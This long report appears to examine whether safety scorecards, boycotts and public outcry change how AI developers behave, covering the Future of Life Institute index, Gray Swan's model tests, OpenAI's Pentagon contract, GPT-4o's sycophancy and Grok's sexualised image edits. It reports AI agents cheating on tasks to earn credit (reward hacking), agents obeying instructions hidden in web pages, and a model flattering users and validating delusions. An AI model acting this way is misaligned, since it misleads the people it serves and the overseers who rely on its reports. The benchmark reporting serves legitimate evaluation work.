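Only Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the institute, has publicly said that the grades affect decisions. He told Axios in July that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that more than half of the companies now answer it, whereas at first hardly any were interested. He did not name a company or a decision. Companies also have a reason to answer the survey because doing so is one of the 37 indicators. xAI, which had taken part before, did not answer in 2026.

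The Future of Life Institute's recommendations have had little visible effect. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026) presents them as ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort", but the first one for Anthropic, restoring its promise to pause, would take far more than modest effort. Anthropic has not done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got an F for safety frameworks in December 2025 and still had not published any six months later.

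One later change does match a criticism. In the summer, a reviewer complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", and in October the company let METR's staff work inside it almost as employees. But Anthropic gave its own reason for this, and METR had already been reviewing its work for some time. Only the timing connects the arrangement to the index.

### Objections to the examiner

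The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, is an advocacy group, and its panel largely shares its concerns. The American Bazaar reported that after the December edition, Tegmark blamed the companies' conduct partly on the lack of regulation. The index appears on the institute's home page among campaigns such as a "Pro-Human AI Declaration".

The institute responds that it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, that they alone assign the grades, and that it publishes the evidence they saw. This is a good answer to the suspicion that staff adjust the results, but it doesn't address the fact that staff choose the questions. For example, one indicator rewards companies for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, though a careful company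 could oppose that ban.

The institute's priorities affect the grades most through the existential safety domain. The institute acknowledges that the main governance frameworks do not explicitly cover this subject, but includes it because leading researchers consider it pressing. The domain's four indicators together count for as much as the ten on information sharing. Six companies got an F in this domain, and none did better than a D+. Without it, Anthropic's overall grade would be a B−.

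Harsh priorities lower every company's grade, but they don't obviously distort the ranking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took the first three places in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, in which a different team asked different questions. However, both the study and the index are weakened by their heavy reliance on what companies publish.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say, has to assume that official reports are true, and often cannot tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. It left out how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose it. To compensate, it chooses indicators on which it can see real differences and asks for more information in the survey. It also uses investigative journalism, which the White House study excluded, so a company can lose marks for something it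 would have preferred to hide.

A company can also lose marks for being open. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said the outside tests ended only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute criticised this and sensibly recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use, but it made no such criticism of the companies that had disclosed nothing on the matter.

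Reviewers' judgement is also hard to check. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much the seven reviewers disagreed, whereas the White House study and the transparency index both report their rates of agreement. Not every reviewer graded every domain. If three people grade a domain and one of them gives a C instead of a B, the company's overall score falls by 0.06, twice the drop that turned OpenAI's C+ into a C. The gap of more than a point between Anthropic and Meta is far too wide for this to matter, but the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is too small to be meaningful. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping grades consistent.

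### Mistral's reply

Mistral came last in its first appearance, with five F grades and a D−. It told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing models. Mistral publishes weights that anyone can download and modify. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt a model and can build in the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

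The argument holds for some indicators. One is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is close to impossible once customers have the weights. Outside researchers can also examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one, but companies get no credit for that in the index.

It does not hold for most of the others. A company with open models can publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey. Mistral promised a framework in Seoul in 2024 but still has none, according to the institute. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models and scored more than twice as high, though the institute attributes much of their rating to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. Regulation has not raised Mistral's score in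 the same way, although the company is based in the European Union.

### Rating the models instead

Grading a company can show who is allowed to stop a release, but very little about how the released model will behave. Only four of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index are sets of benchmark results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* therefore recommends using the grades to compare how suppliers govern themselves, not to rank products. Two ratings published at the start of December 2026 test the models directly.

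Researchers at the security company Gray Swan write their own benchmarks, run new models on them and publish the results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. The researchers keep the test questions private to keep them out of training data, and they collect new attacks through public competitions, in which people have held 8.5 million conversations trying to make models misbehave.

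One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get credit for it. A model that earns rewards in training for passing a check can learn to pass the check without doing the work. Gray Swan gave AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, 25 scenarios of ordinary work and recorded how often they cheated. The results below come from Gray Swan, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

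| Developer | Institute's grade, July 2026 | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google | C (2.01) | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic swap places, since OpenAI's models ranked first through fourth and Anthropic's two best ranked fifth and sixth. Google and xAI keep their order only if Google is judged by its newest model, because the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok.

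The order changes again when the test is whether agents follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the web pages and files they read. According to Fakti.bg, such attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia had worked with Gray Swan on 12 of the tests, but this evidently did not get it a good result.

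Gray Swan's results differ from the letter grades partly because the institute's evidence ends in June, while Gray Swan tested models from November. But the main reason is that a company's models are not all equally safe. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, listed six days earlier, cheated in 18.6%. A single grade for Google could not convey that difference. Anthropic leads the index largely because of its governance and openness, which do not directly affect whether an agent cheats on a task.

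*Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the Safety Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index combines five tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. It measures both because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. One test uses Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,000 prompts written by experts, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Refusing harmful requests counts for more in the final score than answering harmless ones. For now the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

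Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open models itself, without the extra filters that could catch dangerous requests. This imitates a determined attacker, who would not install a filter. It is a fair way to measure how much help an attacker could get, but it provides little information about businesses that run open models behind their own controls, which is the case Mistral had in mind. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also fared worst in Gray Swan's tests.

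Testing models does not remove conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models do very well on the cheating benchmark. Gray Swan publishes a policy on its independence, and the strong results of Google's models against hidden instructions are evidence against general favouritism. But outsiders cannot rerun tests whose questions are secret. Artificial Analysis drew up its list of risks with Microsoft and Nvidia, which both sell models, and Gray Swan is another of its partners.

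Models that can recognise a test are a problem for these ratings too. Gray Swan wants cheating to be very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day, so even a low rate leaves a good deal of misconduct. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time will do so about eight times in a thousand chances.

Kolter hopes the comparisons will start a "race to the top". As with the face recognition audits, a developer can improve its place only by changing its product. Both ratings are only days old, so it is too early to know whether any developer will change its product in response.

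## The ChatGPT boycott over OpenAI's Pentagon contract

In early March 2026, OpenAI amended a military contract three days after announcing it, while users were deleting ChatGPT and downloading Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. No developer has visibly responded so quickly to a scorecard. OpenAI had made the deal after Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use of Claude. The government punished Anthropic for keeping those limits, so the case also involves pressure in the opposite direction.

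### From Anthropic's refusal to OpenAI's amendment

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was running on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. As the talks deteriorated, Scientific American reported that an official had threatened to make the company "pay a price". On 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to agree.

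Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Officials can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons in future and had offered to help make them more reliable. He also noted that the Pentagon had made contradictory threats, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut the company out of military work, and to use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

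On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth also announced the supply chain label, which the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that his company would supply the Pentagon's classified network instead. He had earlier supported Anthropic's stand, and some users accused him of opportunism (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

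OpenAI published parts of the contract on 28 February and announced additions on Monday 2 March. Hegseth issued the formal determination against Anthropic the next day.

The boycott campaign, called QuitGPT, began before the Pentagon contract. A loose group of activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign was already gaining support in early February, and the contract then gave it a much more popular cause.

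### The contract before and after

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints the main clauses of the original text and the additions.

| Subject | Published on 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General use | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
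| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring with such data |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | Excluded without a new agreement, according to OpenAI |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The reference to bought data was the most important addition. The original text protected only "private information", which would have allowed the use of location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Amodei had warned about these purchases four days earlier.

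Critics still found gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that the Pentagon describes as incidental to some other task. OpenAI reports an assurance that intelligence agencies are excluded, but this does not appear in the clauses it published. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's muddled messages that week raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted. OpenAI has also not published the whole contract, a complaint recorded in the San Antonio Observer's *OpenAI Updates Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits Negotiations Looked 'Sloppy'*. The two sides had not yet formally signed the additions when OpenAI announced them.

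The clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's limit because it depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. But the published clauses give a date for only one Pentagon directive, the one on autonomous weapons. OpenAI also runs its models only in data centres, which it says rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. It keeps its own filters and has staff with security clearance working alongside the military. These staff may well notice misuse, but outsiders cannot check whether they do, and OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract.

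Some of the criticism came from current and former OpenAI staff. TechRadar quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the original text had left "legitimate questions unanswered". He thought the new wording dealt with them but added that the world should not have to trust AI labs or intelligence agencies for its safety. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that secrecy would make the effects of military AI very hard to understand.

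Criticism almost certainly caused the amendment. Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the deal, and he attributed the change to the attention the issue had received. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI had planned it before the weekend. It is harder to tell which critics mattered most. Altman admitted in a post to employees, which he published only later, that the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Specialists had found the gap that the amendment closed, while boycotters simply urged people to leave ChatGPT.

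The concession also required OpenAI and the Pentagon to give up fairly little. OpenAI kept the contract, and the Pentagon kept the right to every lawful use outside the stated limits. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute with Anthropic had never been about mass surveillance.

### How many people left ChatGPT

The best-known figures come from the market research company Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. Over the first four days, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% on the 28th, doubling in two days. Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store that day, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than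 ChatGPT for the first time.

Sensor Tower did not publish the numbers behind these percentages. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so a fourfold rise may still involve a small share of users. Deleting an app also does not cancel a subscription. ChatGPT's American daily users fell 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but they ended only 2% below the previous week, so much of that drop was probably the usual weekend dip. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, so Claude could double its audience by attracting fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's users.

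The boycott's own count is even harder to interpret. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-written summary, gives more than 1.5 million participants. The campaign soon claimed 2.5 million. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that total includes people who cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. TechRounder quotes the campaign's website, which calls the figure an estimate from signatures, social media shares and app data, so one person could easily be counted more than once.

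Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, the blogger Alberto imagines 10 million people leaving, 5% of them paying customers. OpenAI would then lose about $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

But the contract was also small, worth at most $200 million. A boycott on the scale Alberto imagined would have cost OpenAI more than that within two years. OpenAI therefore had some financial reason to take the boycott seriously, although it presumably valued good relations with the government far more than one contract.

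### What was left after a month, and after six

The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked three samples of American adults which AI services they had used in the past week.

| Dates in 2026 | Adults surveyed | Used Claude | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 March | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4–3.6% |
| 13–15 March | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7–5.2% |
| 3–5 April | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4–5.4% |

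Claude kept its gain for at least three weeks, and it was the only service in the survey with a statistically significant rise. But the evidence is thin. Each wave included only 50 to 90 Claude users, and the rise is barely significant (p = 0.0448, one-sided) and would not be after correcting for the ten services tested. The first wave began several days after Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract, so the survey has no figure from before the dispute. The survey had no question about why people used Claude, and Epoch AI does not attribute the rise to any event.

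The analysis company Indagari examined card transactions by about 28 million American consumers and found that the number of paying Claude customers grew roughly 75% between January and mid-May. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the growth continued after a spike in March. The people who joined in March may still have left and been replaced by new customers. ChatGPT also kept growing and passed one billion monthly users in May.

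Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor who studies the AI assistant market, found that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" just after the boycott while Anthropic's rose sharply, so the two companies were not simply exchanging customers. He explains in *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) that the controversy drew new attention to AI assistants in general. OpenAI may still have grown less than it otherwise would have.

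Receipts show some movement between the services. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribers, against 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. About a quarter of the people with both subscriptions kept only Claude, and 5% kept only ChatGPT. But the people with both made up only about 6% of the sample, and all of them had chosen Claude two months before the dispute. The gap in retention may mean only that people with two subscriptions find it easier to give one up.

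Anthropic's total revenue is a poor measure of the boycott because it includes sales to businesses and software developers. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the boycott, far more than a few million app downloads could explain. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly attributes this to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' models. Customers who leave for that reason are not buying mainly because of the company's principles.

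### What else attracted people to Claude

In both Lee's and Quiroz-Gutierrez's accounts, Claude made much of its climb up the App Store rankings before the Pentagon dispute, but the accounts differ on how far it still had to rise. Lee reports that it ranked 124th on 28 January and was more than 20 places below the top on 22 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and that it had stayed in the top ten from then on.

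BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising* attributes the rise to the dispute, the advertisements and the popularity of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had also just released a feature that imports a user's saved information from another chatbot, which made switching easier. ChatGPT's share of the American market for AI apps had already fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, with most of the gains going to Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

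*Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues for a larger role for principle, taking Claude's success as a sign that the fit between Anthropic's mission and its market may be more real than critics had assumed. The timing supports this for the first few days. Claude's downloads doubled while those of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose only 9%, so something specific to Claude drove the difference. For the months that followed, the effect of the refusal cannot be separated from that of Claude's other attractions.

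Some of the new users probably also misunderstood what they were rewarding. Anthropic wanted to keep its Pentagon contract, and in his statement Amodei took pride in Claude's use for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Lee, like many others, nevertheless describes Anthropic as having refused to partner with the Pentagon.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its military contracts within days because of this promise, while most promises AI developers make cost them little at the time. Pentagon contractors also may not use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic estimates its losses at billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has tested that estimate. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company also listed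 the dispute among the risks in its prospectus.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk, and it has won one case and lost the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the first designation violated the company's right to free speech. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model. Her decision, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, was still in force after the second ruling.

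On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might add more, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

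On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

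Seventeen former national security officials disagree with the government about how much is at stake. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if the Pentagon may designate it over any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. They note that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination, and they see this as a sign that the reasons came afterwards. The designation doesn't threaten developers without such safeguards, so it puts more cautious companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI did oppose the designation, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms it gave OpenAI.

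The two sides still describe the dispute differently. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, much broader restrictions than the two exceptions Amodei describes. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks.

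### Claude in the Iran war

The Pentagon kept using Claude to support American operations in the Iran war after its talks with Anthropic collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. This was consistent with Amodei's refusal, which had included an offer to keep the models available for as long as the military needed to change suppliers. Al Jazeera had also linked Claude to the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

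Neither of Anthropic's limits clearly forbids such uses, since both leave room for a model that helps people plan attacks. Critics still saw a contradiction. Krishan, for example, contrasted Anthropic's reputation as the safest AI company with its reported link to a strike. Someone who had left ChatGPT for Claude to avoid a chatbot with military uses had moved to another one. There is little sign that Anthropic lost customers over this, because its number of paying consumers was still growing in mid-May, when Indagari's data end.

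### Employees, and the precedent of Project Maven

Employees also put pressure on OpenAI. Almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter during the dispute, Townhall reported, and Altman's first apology went to his staff. A developer can replace a lost subscriber more easily than a leading researcher, so a few hundred signatures may have worried OpenAI's managers more than a much larger number of uninstalls. No published account of the company's internal discussions shows whether they did.

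The best-known earlier protest of this kind was at Google, where thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew its contract, and published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, count this among the notable successes of protest against AI. Google conceded more than OpenAI did, because it gave up the work.

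The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Google cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes over AI and found that success was often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to treat the implementation of a concession as a separate stage that needs continued pressure.

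OpenAI has so far kept its stated position. On 8 July it published national security principles that repeat its bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI needs the Pentagon's consent to change their contract, whereas Google could delete its promise without anyone's consent. But the Pentagon is more likely than OpenAI to want looser terms, and because the full contract is secret, the public might not learn of a change.

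## Product changes after public outcry: GPT-4o and Grok's image editing

OpenAI had given way to public pressure twice before the boycott, both times over GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT until August 2025. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that made the model flatter its users. In August it brought GPT-4o back after users protested against its removal, although OpenAI's tests showed that the replacement flattered people much less. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI conceded less after a louder outcry in January 2026 over sexualised images that their chatbot Grok made of real people.

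### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT follows in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

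Users' approval had helped to cause the problem. In training, a model learns to write answers that earn high scores, and OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score weakened the one that had limited flattery. A small group of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

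The outcry probably hastened OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. OpenAI says it spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so it might have noticed the problem without the publicity. But its own measurements had looked good until the release, and the obvious new information after that was the complaints. The update was also easy to withdraw, because the previous version was ready to use and hardly anyone had come to depend on the new one.

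Criticism improved the explanation too. The first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said mainly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a blogger who had called that statement "relatively thin", welcomed the much fuller account that OpenAI published on 2 May. It promised several changes to the checks before a release:

- OpenAI would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when tests with users looked good.
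- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

Outsiders can't really check the first promise, because they rarely learn of a model that OpenAI holds back, but they can check the last. The promised tests appeared in August in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the model that replaced it scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, the new model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying ones.

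OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself. It also used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, so the model may do better on these tests than in conversations unlike those it trained on. Even so, the company changed how it trained a model after a public failure, and neither of the two scorecards has clearly led to a comparable change.

### The return of GPT-4o in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and, without notice, removed GPT-4o and several other models from each ChatGPT account as it received the new one. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes a statement from the week before in which OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

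Users protested immediately. *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* (Platformer) quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that complaints quickly filled a public question session with Altman. On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

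Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August (*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026). About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Some posts did both. Many writers objected to losing their choice of model, and Lai concludes that this loss turned private grievances into a collective protest, although the statistics show only an association. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

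With GPT-4o, public pressure worked against safety. By OpenAI's own measure, the restored model was almost three times as sycophantic as its replacement, and the people most attached to it were probably among those most exposed to its faults. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in successive GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If that is right, this tuning helped cause the protest. Newgas, writing on the forum LessWrong, compares OpenAI to a cigarette company that has discovered its product is addictive, but he also thinks much of the anger came from a botched launch that left users with lower usage limits and worse models.

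OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o also has a reasonable defence. People who had been asking the model for advice about their lives could be hurt by losing it suddenly, a point Willison credits to the professor Casey Fiesler. Others had built their work around it. GPT-5 remained the default, and free users did not get GPT-4o back. Restoring the model for a short, fixed period would have met most of these concerns, but OpenAI set no end date and kept it for six months.

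OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, it would understate the model's use among people who could. The model is still available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

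OpenAI says that feedback from the protest over GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have a warmer personality and let users adjust the tone. OpenAI does not report in its announcement whether the added warmth brought back any of GPT-4o's flattery.

### What a company hears from its users

Complaints about a new model seldom concern safety, judging by *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026). They used language models to classify 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 by theme and by sentiment towards each AI model. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release. People complained about removed features, forced upgrades and poorer performance. These complaints decreased after GPT-5.1,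 but there was little new enthusiasm.

The largest favourable shift followed the release of Claude 4, and the study attributes it to Anthropic's programming tool becoming widely available. Across the releases it discusses in detail, the main themes are performance, access, price and personality, and none concerns how carefully a company tested its model. A company that relied on such posts would have learned that users missed GPT-4o's warmth, but not that GPT-5 was less likely to encourage a delusion.

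Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users are more technical and quicker to try new products than most people. Their sentiment classification agreed fairly well with human judgement, but they checked it on only 150 posts. OpenAI has much better data of its own, including cancellations, which may have mattered more in August than anything on Reddit.

### How Grok came to undress people

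Grok is built into X, Musk's social network, where anyone could reply to a photograph and ask the chatbot to alter it. In late December 2025 many users began asking Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and it posted the results publicly.

The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these people, 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger, with ages estimated by Google's Gemini model. A separate count on 5 and 6 January found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

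| Date in 2026 | Governments and regulators | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report the images to prosecutors | |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain its safeguards | |
| 9 January | The British prime minister mentions a possible ban on X | Only paying subscribers can have Grok post images on X |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
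| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation | X says Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 21–23 January | The Philippines and Malaysia lift their blocks | xAI promises to remove some tools, and X adds safeguards |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block | |
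| 19 March | | Only paying subscribers can make images on Grok's website and app |

### Reputation or legal threat

Bad publicity alone achieved little. Journalists had reported similar images in May 2025, and the practice continued for more than seven months. In early January, Musk posted laughing emojis about a picture of a toaster in a bikini, and xAI sent journalists the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". The first restriction, which limited the feature to paying users, came on the day of Ofcom's deadline.

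The second restriction came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and within four days of the first national block. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that X could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue in Britain, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order internet providers to block the site. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* adds that the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

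The terms of the January rules also suggest that X was responding to legal risk. According to the newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, in any country. But X would stop users from generating new images of real people in such clothing only where these are illegal. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have little reason to keep offering that feature anywhere, so the limit fits better with a concern about prosecution. The worldwide ban on editing fits either motive.

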